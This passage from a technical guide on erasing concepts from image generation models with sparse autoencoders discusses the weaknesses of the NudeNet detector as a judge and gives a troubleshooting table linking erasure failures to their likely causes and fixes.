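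NudeNet also makes mistakes on the parts it is supposed to detect. *VisualErase* (2026) found that male torsos, armour and puppets could trigger it. At a threshold of 0.45, NudeNet counted 30.5% of one set of attacks on the paper's own method as successful, but a stricter rule found no recognisable explicit anatomy in any of them. However, the stricter rule missed four of 19 positive cases in a check on 83 images. Detectors often miss nudity too. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that one missed 21% of cases on real images.

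A reasonable compromise is to count only explicit body parts, score clothed people separately, and have a person check a random sample from every group. The sample should include images that the automatic judge accepted, because those contain the distortions it misses.

### From symptoms to causes

The table lists common failures and what to try first. Most have more than one possible cause, so it is best to make one change at a time and repeat the test on the held-out neighbours.

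| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| All people look worse after erasing one person | $S$ contains a general feature such as "man" or "face", or the gate opens for everyone | Add ordinary people to the retain set and check how often the gate opens |
| One neighbour disappears and the others are fine | Only that neighbour shares a feature with the target | Score features against the worst neighbour; if no specific features remain, retrain the SAE with labels |
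| Neighbours in the retain set survive, but held-out ones don't | The retain set is too narrow, or a supervised SAE has only learned its labels | Add more varied close neighbours, then test on new ones |
| A neighbour is fine alone but damaged beside the target | Absorption, overlapping directions, or an edit that overwrites shared image patches | Use a milder multiplier, or guide the masked region towards a safe prompt |
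| The target is still recognisable | The search missed some of its features, subtraction removed too many, or part of it lies in the reconstruction error | Collect features from more prompts, tolerate one or two retained items per feature, then strengthen the multiplier |
| The target returns through a related prompt, as Van Gogh's style did for "starry night" in *Erasing with Precision* (2025) | The related prompt activates features outside $S$, or too few to open the gate | Add such prompts when collecting features and setting the gate |
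| Artefacts appear where the target was | The multiplier pushes activations outside their normal range | Move the multiplier towards 0, or replace the patches instead |
| Artefacts appear everywhere, even on unrelated prompts | The method discards the reconstruction error, or adds a fixed vector to every input | Add the error back, and scale only features that fire |
| An earlier target returns after a new erasure | The edits interfere with each other | Retune them together and retest every target |
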